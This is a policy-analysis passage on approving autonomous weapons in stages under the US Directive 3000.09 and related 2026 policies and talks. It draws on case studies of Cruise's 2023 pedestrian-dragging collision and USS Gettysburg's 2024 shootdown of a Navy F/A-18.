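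The air-defence system does not qualify for the first exemption. In the early stages of fielding, crews approve each attack, but the force intends to let the system fire automatically later, and the directive counts a weapon with both modes as autonomous. The second exemption fits much better. In stages four and five, crews supervise short bursts of fire against large missile attacks, which is close to the use the directive describes. The case would be less clear if the system were protecting soldiers on the move, because the exemption covers installations and crewed platforms and doesn't mention troops in the open.

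These exemptions depend on what a weapon is for and whether someone supervises it, not on how much damage it could do. An American force would need both reviews for a Harpy, a munition that can hit only one wrong target, but might need neither for sixty air-defence units with 960 interceptors. There is a case for treating them differently, because armed forces have decades of experience with supervised defences, a crew is usually close by to switch them off, and a base under missile attack may not survive a long wait for approvals. But the Patriot was also a supervised defensive weapon when it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, so the exemption may cover the kind of weapon whose failures are best documented.

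A strict reading of "supervised" would narrow the exemption. The directive requires that operators be able to stop the weapon, even after it malfunctions, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If crews in an exercise take a minute to stop a unit that launches every 10 seconds, someone has to decide whether six wrong launches are acceptable. If they aren't, the weapon arguably doesn't count as supervised and needs the senior review. A test with inserted errors could therefore help decide which procedure applies, although the directive doesn't require such a test at that point.

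An exempt weapon still has to pass testing and a legal review. The department's acquisition rules must also require programmes to document why a weapon is exempt, both before formal development and before fielding. Commanders may not use the weapon outside its exempt role without specific approval. For example, a battery that is exempt because it defends a base would need that approval to fire automatically at aircraft far beyond the base.

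Officials can also avoid the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Any of the under secretaries involved or the vice chairman may then ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's testing rules, but the directive sets no time limit on it and doesn't require a review afterwards. A weapon could therefore enter service to meet an emergency and remain in service after the emergency ends.

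Outsiders can't tell how well any of this works. Before the 2023 rewrite, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, which had existed since 2012, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. After the rewrite, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Secrecy about individual weapons may be justified, but without even a count of approvals and refusals, outsiders can't judge whether the review ever stops a dangerous weapon.

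### What the reviewers check

At the first review, officials examine the design and the plans for testing it. Among other things, they verify that the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to everything else nearby. At the second review, they need evidence that the weapon and its crews perform as planned. The table compares some of the requirements for fielding with what the air-defence force could offer.

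| Requirement before fielding | Evidence the force could offer | What the directive leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Crews can exercise appropriate human judgement | Results of the inserted-error test | What share of errors crews must catch |
| Tests reflect realistic conditions, including enemy action | Shadow running, plus exercises with jamming and decoys | How much testing is enough |
| Safety measures minimise the probability and consequences of failure | Upper bound on the software's errors; limit of four launches per burst | What level of risk is acceptable |
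| Monitoring would detect changes in conditions, data or use | Automatic logs and continued shadow running | How large a change should stop the weapon |
| Developers can correct unintended behaviour quickly | A timed repair of a planted fault | How to confirm that a hurried repair is safe |

The directive's definition of failure includes human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations, as well as software faults. Under that definition, the loss of the Tornado was a failure of the weapon system, whether one blames the crew, the missing codes or the classification criteria. Testing must also include an analysis of unanticipated "emergent" behaviour, which arises when parts interact. An STPA of the kind described earlier would be a sensible way to meet that requirement.

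The standard of proof is much less definite. Tests must give "sufficient confidence", to a standard that matches the possible consequences of a wrong engagement. This is reasonable, since a weapon that might hit an airliner needs stronger evidence than one that might hit an empty drone. But the directive sets no figures, though it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. One set of reviewers could accept 96,000 friendly tracks without a wrong engagement, another could insist on 3 million, and both could say they had followed the directive. A programme should therefore get its reviewers to agree on a number at the first review, before anyone knows whether the weapon will meet it.

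### Whether a human must be in the loop

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, so a commander who understands a weapon and decides where and when to switch it on might satisfy the directive without anyone approving individual attacks.

Officials have nevertheless described the policy differently. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one who said the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That seems to conflict with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. The statement could be true if "in the loop" includes the person who switches the weapon on, but then a Harpy also has a human in the loop, and the phrase no longer distinguishes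 between kinds of control.

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 uses "human in the loop" more narrowly, to describe current systems in which a person initiates actions. This account comes from Bloomberg, which reviewed the unpublished document, in a report republished by NDTV. The doctrine's new chapter on future AI systems with human monitoring suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

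Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". This doesn't directly contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the new chapter concerns the future. The word "critical" is also ambiguous, since it might cover a decision to allow automatic fire for the next ten minutes but not the 16 launches that follow. The doctrine by itself changes little for a force seeking approval, because it describes how commanders should choose what to attack and doesn't certify any weapon.

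### Whether fielding must happen in stages

The directive also does not require staged fielding. A weapon can go straight from its second review to full fielding if the reviewers agree. The directive does require a new senior review when a modified weapon falls outside its earlier approval because its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures are substantially different.

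Some steps in the air-defence plan could trigger that rule, such as moving the units to another theatre or letting them attack aircraft as well as missiles. The list does not include adding units or keeping them in service longer. An approval given when the force had two units could therefore cover all 60, even though a shared fault could then do 30 times the damage. The list also leaves room for dispute about software. Each 90-day update might be too small to make a substantial difference, but after three years of updates the software could have little in common with the version the officials approved.

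Reviewers could solve much of this by defining the scope narrowly. They might approve ten units in one region, with a human authorising each attack, and require another decision for anything wider. The force could help by submitting its whole stage plan and asking which gates the senior officials want to decide themselves. That would add work for three busy officials, and programme staff under time pressure have little reason to propose it.

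A more recent policy comes closer to staging. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the fielding of defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo tells officials to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk, so that units can use a system while others finish the paperwork. It also tells commanders to weigh the risks of both delaying and using the system. There is a strong case for both instructions at a base that drones attack every week.

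Conditional approval suits staged fielding if the conditions limit where and how units use the system and the approval lapses unless new evidence arrives. The weak point is the phrase "testing points to low or manageable risk", because a short test without failures can point to low risk even when the rate of rare failures is ten times too high. The memo also bars a service from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This avoids duplicate work but may spread one reviewer's mistake to every service. Any refusal needs a signed explanation, so an official with doubts may find it easier to approve.

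### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The procedure described here comes from the directive's January 2023 text. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and ordered a review every year after that. No update appears to have become public by early December, though the department may have issued one without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Anyone seeking approval would have to ask the department's policy office which version applies.

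The memorandum gives some idea of what an update might contain. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to ensure that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Having a person on the loop could meet that definition, so it doesn't imply that someone must approve each attack. The memorandum also calls for standard methods of testing AI for national security within 120 days, and for plans that include an AI test range. Both would help a force that has to show its simulator is trustworthy.

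CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive has a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Yearly revision should help the rules keep up with the technology, but the rules might change while a force is still carrying out a stage plan, since the plan for the air-defence system takes at least 350 days. A new edition would need to specify whether a weapon that passed its first review under the old criteria must meet the new ones at its second.

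DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how he would prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies from a revised policy written on a "compressed" timetable. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. A law would be harder to change than a directive, which the department can rewrite and its deputy secretary can partly waive. But authority over lethal force is about as flexible a phrase as "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the provision's effect would depend on its detailed wording.

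### The offices that buy and test weapons

A programme office has to turn these policies into contracts, test plans and schedules. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), by Lugo and Davis of Purdue University, examines how well the Software Acquisition Pathway supports that work. The pathway is the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software and is designed for frequent releases.

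They invented two programmes, one to buy an AI system and one to buy conventional software. They divided each into a series of episodes and followed them through the pathway's planning phase, examining each required document and decision. For each one, they asked whether official guidance gave explicit, partial or no support for what an AI system needs.

The pathway handled modular development and cybersecurity well. It gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing how a model had changed, deciding when to retrain it or dealing with a gradual loss of performance. It covered human oversight only partly, because the relevant controls were spread among supplementary documents and missing from the ones programme offices use to run the pathway. Lugo and Davis concluded that each office has to work out its own interpretation. They recommended an AI branch of the pathway and changes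 to the standard documents.

The study's list of 20 principal policies and guides doesn't include Directive 3000.09, presumably because the study covers AI in general and not just weapons. A weapon's programme office would also have that directive to consult. The study examines what the guidance contains, so it can't show how often real programmes neglect oversight. A capable office might do everything necessary without explicit instructions. Still, the study identifies a plausible way for a weapon to reach its fielding review with a poor display and no test of its operators, which is that none of the documents the office had to complete required a good display or an operator test.

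The office that independently checks weapons testing has also shrunk. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of major programmes and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met those standards. The directive also makes this office responsible for standards on collecting data after fielding, which a stage plan depends on. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous staff, saying a review had found redundant work. The armed services conduct most of the tests themselves, so testing can continue, but fewer people are left to notice when a service has tested its own weapon too gently, as the department seeks to field many more autonomous weapons.

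Much of that expansion is meant to go through the new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) reports that a four-star officer will lead it. The command did not yet exist in early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that calls for nominating a commander by 7 January and reaching initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

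Accounts differ on whether Congress must approve a new combatant command. Vincent writes that creating one requires authorisation by law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can establish one under existing law and notify Congress, but that the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

Who would test the command's weapons matters more for safety. The Senate committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would create a similar command with its own budget and authority over operational testing. Operators would be closely involved in testing, which Ding would welcome, and results would reach developers sooner. But the commander whose job is to field autonomous weapons quickly would also control the tests that might delay them. The Navy avoids that conflict in its submarine safety programme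 by using outside auditors. If Congress creates the command in this form, a well-staffed test office outside it would matter even more than it does now.

### The negotiations in Geneva

Outside the United States, no treaty sets a common procedure for approving autonomous weapons, and none is likely before 2028. The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, ended their review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on Politico and NPR, reports that they agreed to "elaborate" an instrument based on the law of war, and that government experts are due to report in 2028. The countries did not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding.

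The convention works by consensus, so one country can stop a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. According to two EU diplomats, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting that it be binding. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria wanted firmer rules but softened their positions in the final hours for fear of getting nothing. The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for binding rules within a year.

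The experts can build on the group's earlier work. In 2019 the group agreed on principles that keep humans responsible for decisions to use weapons and make risk assessment part of design, testing and deployment. In its 2023 report, it said that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and should train its operators. Later drafts, on which states had not agreed, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is about as open to interpretation as the American phrase.

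These limits cover most of the things that a stage can widen, but they don't amount to staged fielding, because they can stay the same for a weapon's whole life and can be relaxed without evidence. A limit on scale could include the number of units, which the American directive doesn't list among the changes that require a new review.

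## What staged introduction has caught and missed

There is little public evidence about weapons fielded in stages. Driverless cars give some idea of how staged introduction works in practice, because companies released them city by city and had to answer to regulators. Ship air defence shows how long faults can persist in a mature weapon. The technology is decades old and people normally approve its launches, yet in December 2024 an American cruiser shot down an American jet.

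### Cruise's expansion

Cruise, a San Francisco company that General Motors bought in 2016, followed something close to a stage plan. It began offering driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. In September 2022 it got permits for Phoenix and began preparing to enter Austin. General Motors told investors that "safety will continue to be the gating metric" as the service grew. These details come from the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator.

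By October 2023 the cars had driven more than five million miles, by Cruise's count, without injuring a pedestrian. By the rule of three, that is good evidence that they injured fewer than one pedestrian every 1.7 million miles. It is very weak evidence about deaths, since Kalra and Paddock calculated that 275 million miles would be needed. Cars ten times as deadly as human drivers would still have had a 58 percent chance of covering five million miles without killing anyone.

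### The collision of 2 October 2023

At about 9.29 p.m. a pedestrian stepped into a crossing in central San Francisco against the signal and paused in a traffic lane. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her forward underneath it for about 20 feet before stopping. She survived with serious injuries. The police considered the Nissan's driver most at fault.

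Cruise called its car's first impact unavoidable, but the car's software caused the dragging that followed. According to Cruise, the software mistook a frontal collision for a side impact. The car then began to pull over, which is usually sensible after a minor collision because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, but was a terrible response with a person under the car.

For the collision to happen, a driver had to hit a pedestrian and knock her into the next lane, and the self-driving car had to misjudge the impact and then pull over, which was safe only if nobody was underneath. If such a collision happens about once in five million miles, a first stage of one million miles has an 82 percent chance of passing without one. An analyst using STPA might have found the hazard without any driving, by asking when the command to pull over would be dangerous.

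People were monitoring the cars remotely, but they seem to have had no chance to help. Cruise's assistance centre in Arizona received the first report of any accident. According to notes of an internal interview, one operator there saw the pedestrian land on the bonnet and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel couldn't question either operator. A remote supervisor who first looks at a car after it has hit someone is poorly placed to prevent its next movement, especially if it moves only 20 feet.

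### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise had plenty of evidence within hours that its car had dragged the pedestrian. Contractors reached the street within 15 minutes, and one later described a trail of blood leading to the car. A full video from nine cameras was ready at 2.14 a.m., but the company's system didn't notify anyone until 6.28, when it had finished processing the rest of the car's data. By then an engineer had worked out from other data that the pedestrian was dragged, and he had told colleagues at 3.45. More than 100 employees had that information before the company met officials later that day.

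The employees who met the regulators did not mention the dragging. They planned to rely on the full video to show it, but in three meetings a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise's executives were preoccupied with news stories that blamed their car for the first impact. They showed journalists a clip that ended before the Cruise car touched the pedestrian, and the company didn't correct its public account after learning about the dragging.

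Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but didn't find that anyone had set out to deceive the regulators. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators, so its view of Cruise's intentions deserves some caution. The firm also didn't assess whether the cars were safe.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise then took its vehicles off streets across the United States. Fortune (2024) reports that General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off nearly a quarter of Cruise's almost 4,000 employees.

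The 22-day delay between the collision and the suspension was a failure of the approval process as well as the car. A regulator can't send a system back to an earlier stage if it doesn't know what the system did. Cruise had written a response plan for its most serious accidents, but at least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff abandoned it that night because it involved too much manual work. A force that relies on a safety board should therefore send it the weapon's logs automatically, without waiting for the programme office to decide how to present them. The force should also rehearse its response at night, with whoever is on duty.

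### The state of USS Gettysburg

The cruiser USS Gettysburg carries Aegis, the combat system that USS Vincennes used in 1988. In late 2024 the Gettysburg was in charge of air and missile defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. American Homefront Project's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025) records that the cruiser had recently returned to sea after years of modernisation. On 4 December, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) announced the release of the Navy's investigation of the shootdown, which was published with many redactions.

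The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system failed repeatedly before the shootdown. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's analysis of the investigation, reports that the watch officer's logbook showed an average of 11 faults a day during the preceding week in Mode 5, the IFF mode the ships and jets were using. Mode 5 failed five more times in the last five hours. The crew reset it each time but didn't tell the strike group, whose standing orders required every American unit to have fully working IFF.

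Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been unreliable for weeks. On the day of the shootdown it was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. Greenwich time, according to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*. Crew members also described identification friend or foe (IFF) information that was out of date or failed to appear. Shukla writes that the ship deployed with known problems in IFF, Link 16 and a third system for sharing radar data.

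Many of the people who had to work around these faults barely knew one another's procedures. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier. The cruiser joined the carrier in the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the shootdown. One strike-group official told investigators he would have liked more than two days sailing together, because the group had no time to find out what didn't work and try something else.

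### The two missiles

On 21 December the carrier launched its first strike against the Houthis in Yemen, who replied with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg expected. The carrier group reassigned some of its jets to defence, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. His crew had a couple of printed slides from the planning meeting, but the slides left out the plan for the defending aircraft.

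By late evening, two F/A-18s were still approaching the carrier, one of them a tanker that had just refuelled the other, but people on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The cruiser's display marked the two jets as "unknown". The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

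The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over in the ship's combat centre and didn't know the IFF had a fault. Similarly, the Tornado's aircrew in 2003 thought their IFF was working. A missing reply seemed to be due to the aircraft, but the equipment may have been at fault.

The Gettysburg detected the two tracks at 11.23 p.m. Greenwich time and fired its first missile a minute or two later. The captain believed this was self-defence. The jet's crew saw the launch and assumed the missile was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected, and rescuers picked them up from the sea. Somebody in the strike group knew what the jet was, because it had already checked in with the carrier for landing.

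About 40 seconds after the first launch, the cruiser fired at the second F/A-18, five nautical miles behind. Its pilot accelerated with afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it. The launches also endangered the ship's own helicopter, which was coming in to land. The first dazzled the helicopter's crew through their night-vision goggles, and the ship launched the second missile with the helicopter still close by.

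Investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found that he had little awareness of the wider situation and that his team couldn't help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) adds that crew members relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. But the equipment had failed to identify the jets as friendly, and people then treated "unknown" as a missile. This mistake differs from accepting a computer's positive identification and may need different training.

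### How the strike group supervised the ship

The Gettysburg's captain was in the loop for each launch. His superiors were effectively on the loop, because the strike group used "command by negation", in which a subordinate acts without waiting for permission and a superior can overrule him. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, investigators found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second firing.

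That would have been hard in 40 seconds, especially for anyone who believed the first target was a missile. The slow response afterwards is more worrying. At 11.25 p.m. the group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on what the group had taken for a missile, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the group's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. A ship firing every 40 seconds could have launched seven more missiles in that time.

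These timings suggest that the earlier estimates of damage potential for the hypothetical air-defence system were too low. The estimate for human approval of each attack assumed one wrong launch per unit, but the Gettysburg launched two missiles. If every crew did the same, the maximum for 60 units would double to 120 wrong launches. With a human on the loop, a delay of five minutes instead of one would let every unit empty its magazine.

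The case also gives some support to human approval. The Gettysburg targeted a third jet but did not fire, and a system that fired automatically at every unidentified incoming track might have fired on that one too. It isn't clear who or what prevented the launch. So much is redacted that nobody outside the Navy can tell whether the crew recognized their mistake or ran out of time to repeat it.

### What earlier use had revealed

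The Navy had plenty of operational experience. A Navy official told reporters that more than 30 of its surface warships had taken part in the fighting, and according to Seck, the Houthis had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times since October 2023. Parts of the system had repeatedly proved unreliable. But the Navy had not yet faced a night when the IFF was failing, the new shift didn't know it, cruise missiles had just been arriving and jets were still returning.

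One of the IFF faults also turned out to exist across the fleet. In TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an officer says the problem of making IFF work with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue". The Navy spent more than $55 million the following year correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Many ships had therefore carried the same fault during a long campaign, in a technology that had been at sea for decades.

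Crews had probably grown used to resetting the identification friend or foe (IFF) system. An operator who resets it 11 times a day without harm comes to see this as part of the job. NASA's managers were falsely reassured in the same way about the shuttle's O-rings. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the group.

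A gate that counted IFF failures automatically would have detected the problem within a day. Acting on it would have been harder, because the Gettysburg was there to defend the carrier and the Houthis were attacking. But the strike group could have kept the cruiser in place and required it to ask the carrier about any unidentified track near the landing route, or kept returning jets farther from it until the IFF worked.

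The failures behind the two accidents became visible in different ways:

| Failure | What earlier use had shown | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath | No pedestrian injuries in more than five million miles | A rare collision |
| Gettysburg's IFF failed | About 11 faults a day | Already known to the crew |
| Other ships had a related IFF fault | Many operations without a similar loss | Checks after the shootdown |
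| The cruiser and carrier worked together badly | Seven days together out of 45 | A real attack while jets were landing |

Early stages are clearly good at finding faults that occur every day, but finding them does not ensure that anyone fixes them. Discovering the Cruise failure required either a great many miles of driving or an analyst who thought of it. The Gettysburg's faults were already familiar, but it took combat for them to lead to a shootdown. A more realistic exercise that combined a simulated attack, returning aircraft, broken IFF and a change of shift might have produced the same mistake without a live missile.

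### How quickly each system stopped

Cruise was slow to begin its withdrawal, which was inexcusable from a regulator's point of view, and then withdrew almost completely. In the three weeks before the suspension, its other cars could have made the same mistake, but only after an unlucky collision of their own, so the chance of a repeat on any one day was probably small.

On the Gettysburg, the next opportunity for a mistake came 40 seconds later, so pulling the weapon out of service the following week would not have helped the second aircraft. A stage plan therefore needs an immediate way to stop firing as well as a slower way to withdraw the system. Given the investigators' criticism of the watch officer, one simple precaution could be to give anyone who hears a credible report of friendly fire both the authority and the duty to order an immediate ceasefire, even before knowing which ship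 fired.

Shukla reports that after the shootdown the strike group sharply reduced its flights and tightened its procedures for air and missile defence. But aircrew accounts appeared on social media, and investigators found that the aircrew were upset because they saw no action to prevent another incident. A year later, Navy officials said the software repairs were still under way across the fleet. They also described 15 new training initiatives, which may help crews cope with the faults until the repairs are finished.

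Stopping is also much easier for a taxi service than for a ship under attack. Cruise's customers can take a bus if it parks its cars, but a commander who stops defending a carrier may expose thousands of sailors, so he has a serious reason to keep using equipment he knows is faulty. The stage plan for the hypothetical air-defence system therefore keeps older batteries in place, although an idle second system is expensive and won't be available everywhere.

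### Where the comparison breaks down

An enemy may change its tactics in response to a software update. Other drivers in San Francisco could be careless or worse, but they weren't trying to make a Cruise car drag a pedestrian, and drivers' mistakes don't usually change because a company has updated its software. The Houthis probably didn't know about the Gettysburg's IFF, yet their attack put its crew under pressure and changed where the jets were. An enemy that did know could time its missiles to arrive with returning aircraft. Publishing an investigation helps other navies avoid the same mistake but may also help an opponent cause it.

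Safe miles therefore remain useful evidence for longer than friendly tracks that a weapon has handled without error. A car that has learned to handle Phoenix may struggle with Boston's snow, but the snow does not adapt to the car as an enemy may adapt to a weapon.

Cars also produce far more useful data than air-defence systems, because they do their job all day, whereas an air-defence crew may wait months for a real attack. Cruise had video of its collision from nine cameras in less than five hours, and car companies can divide their crashes by the miles they have driven. There is no public count of how many friendly aircraft the Gettysburg tracked correctly, so nobody outside the Navy can calculate its error rate. Its 11 IFF faults a day suggest that it had been close to firing on friendly jets for weeks before the night it fired two missiles at them, though that night could also have been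 a rare failure in a long good record.

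## Judging whether stages are enough

A weapon can pass every check in a staged fielding plan and still have a rare, severe fault, as the records of Cruise's cars and the Navy's ship defences suggest. Staging may still be worthwhile, but a force has to decide whether it is enough by itself or whether some limits on the weapon should be permanent.

### The case for staging

Staging is very good at finding common failures while few units are in service. If the invented air-defence system were 100 times worse than its requirement, its first two live stages would almost certainly reveal this, with at most ten units in the field. Crews also get months of practice while they still approve each attack.

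The early stages let a force compare the new weapon with the people and equipment it will replace. The stage plan keeps older batteries in place, so the old and new systems can follow the same aircraft. Suppose they follow 90,000 friendly tracks in stage two, and the older crews mislabel three in every 1,000 while the new system mislabels one. The older crews would mislabel about 270 tracks and the new system about 90, a difference far too big to be chance.

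Michael Horowitz told Schneider that an autonomous weapon is ready when it is at least as good as existing weapons. This is a sensible standard, because a force that rejects a new weapon usually keeps using an old one that also makes mistakes. Horowitz also thought commanders had a strong incentive to make sure weapons are reliable, since their lives depend on it. That incentive is weaker for rare failures, which most commanders will never see. The Army's trust in the Patriot, for example, grew during long periods without a visible error.

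Delay also carries risks. Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in Blaze Media (2026) that restraint could mean losing American ships and sailors to missiles too fast for any human operator. Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov thought his country had to field AI-equipped drones quickly and widely or fall behind, according to VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*.

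In the air-defence plan, 170 days pass between the start of shadow running and the day all 60 units are in service. Suppose an enemy fires 200 missiles at the region in that time, and the older batteries stop 80 percent of them while the new ones would stop 90 percent. Waiting lets about 20 more missiles through, and if each kills two people, 40 die. Now suppose the force fields the new system immediately, and it makes ten times as many wrong engagements as the requirement allows. It would shoot down about ten friendly fighters in 170 days and kill at most about 20 aircrew, so even with this error rate, immediate fielding would save lives.

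That result depends heavily on the threat. Waiting would be safer if the enemy fired fewer than about 100 missiles, which includes peacetime, when it fires none. Shooting down one airliner with 150 people aboard would also reverse the result.

### Combinations that need the whole force

A dangerous combination may need more units than the early stages contain. The Patriot's ghost tracks, for example, needed at least two radars close together. Two units make one pair, ten make 45 and sixty make 1,770, so stage two tests less than 3 percent of the pairs in the full force. For groups of three, the share is about a third of 1 percent. The real numbers are smaller because only neighbouring units are likely to affect each other, but the number of possible interactions still grows much faster than the number of units.

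Shadow running addresses part of this problem because it connects 60 radars before the first live stage, but interactions that involve launches stay hidden until later. Stopping at the first wrong engagement then works well if the trigger reaches one unit at a time. If it reaches all 60 together, the first failure is also the largest, and the earlier stages will not have reduced it.

### Moving from peace to war

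Peacetime stages don't expose a weapon to the conditions of war. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, made this point in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018). He argued that companies can try driverless cars on public roads, but military tests can't really reproduce what an enemy will do.

Repeated trials can even make a weapon less suited to war. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers who keep adjusting a weapon to suit one setting may make it worse in others. A weapon trained on many landscapes, including tropical ones, might do badly in the tropics if it was validated only in temperate Europe.

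A force can respond by treating the outbreak of war as a new stage and returning to human approval of each attack. It would learn quickly, because in the earlier jamming example, 60 units would make a false request about once every two days if an enemy jammed a fifth of the tracks. Crews would have a chance to refuse each one. But the automatic mode would be unavailable in the opening days, when the enemy may well launch its largest attack.

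### An enemy who waits

An enemy that finds a way to turn the weapon on friendly aircraft has good reason to save it for full fielding, when the exploit would affect 60 units instead of the two in stage one. If the enemy can use it only once and wants to affect as many units as possible, waiting is the better choice as long as the exploit has more than a 1 in 30 chance of still working by then. If each software update has a 20 percent chance of removing the flaw by accident, the exploit still has a 41 percent chance of working after four updates.

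Early fielding also gives the enemy a chance to study the weapon. VTC News describes two Russian intelligence reports based on a damaged Bumblebee that Russian forces had captured at the front. The Bumblebee is a Ukrainian drone whose software can finish an attack by itself.

The enemy also can't be sure that an exploit works on the real weapon without trying it, and trying it may reveal it. The force's own red teams might find the flaw first. But in a crisis, regular updates may lead an enemy that expects to lose an exploit to use it immediately. Breaking Defense describes this "use it or lose it" pressure for cyber weapons. A permanent limit on how many units run the same software is a more dependable precaution, since it reduces what the enemy gains by waiting.

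### Fielding in wartime

Gates are hardest to keep when a force badly needs the weapon. Livingstone's *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026) describes Ukraine as an outnumbered country whose front line is increasingly held by machines. Software that guides a drone through the last part of its flight has raised hit rates there from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, according to a CSIS study summarised in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). One or two drones can then do the work of eight or nine, and few commanders would wait a year for that improvement.

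Ukraine has nevertheless added autonomy gradually, with or without a formal stage plan. In 2024 its armed forces bought 10,000 drones with AI, when the country was making about two million drones a year. Bumblebee drones had made more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025, according to the manufacturer's documents. A pilot chooses each target before the software takes over.

That June, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled nearby in trucks. Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal, continued along planned routes using AI and set off their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, which reports this, adds that people still largely choose the targets.

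This resembles staging in its effects. Ukraine first automated a narrow task in a small share of its drones, and each attack drone of this kind can usually hit only one wrong target. The war also tested the drones in realistic conditions that no test range could provide. But none of these accounts includes a count of wrong targets hit, so they are much better evidence that the drones hit something than that they hit the right target.

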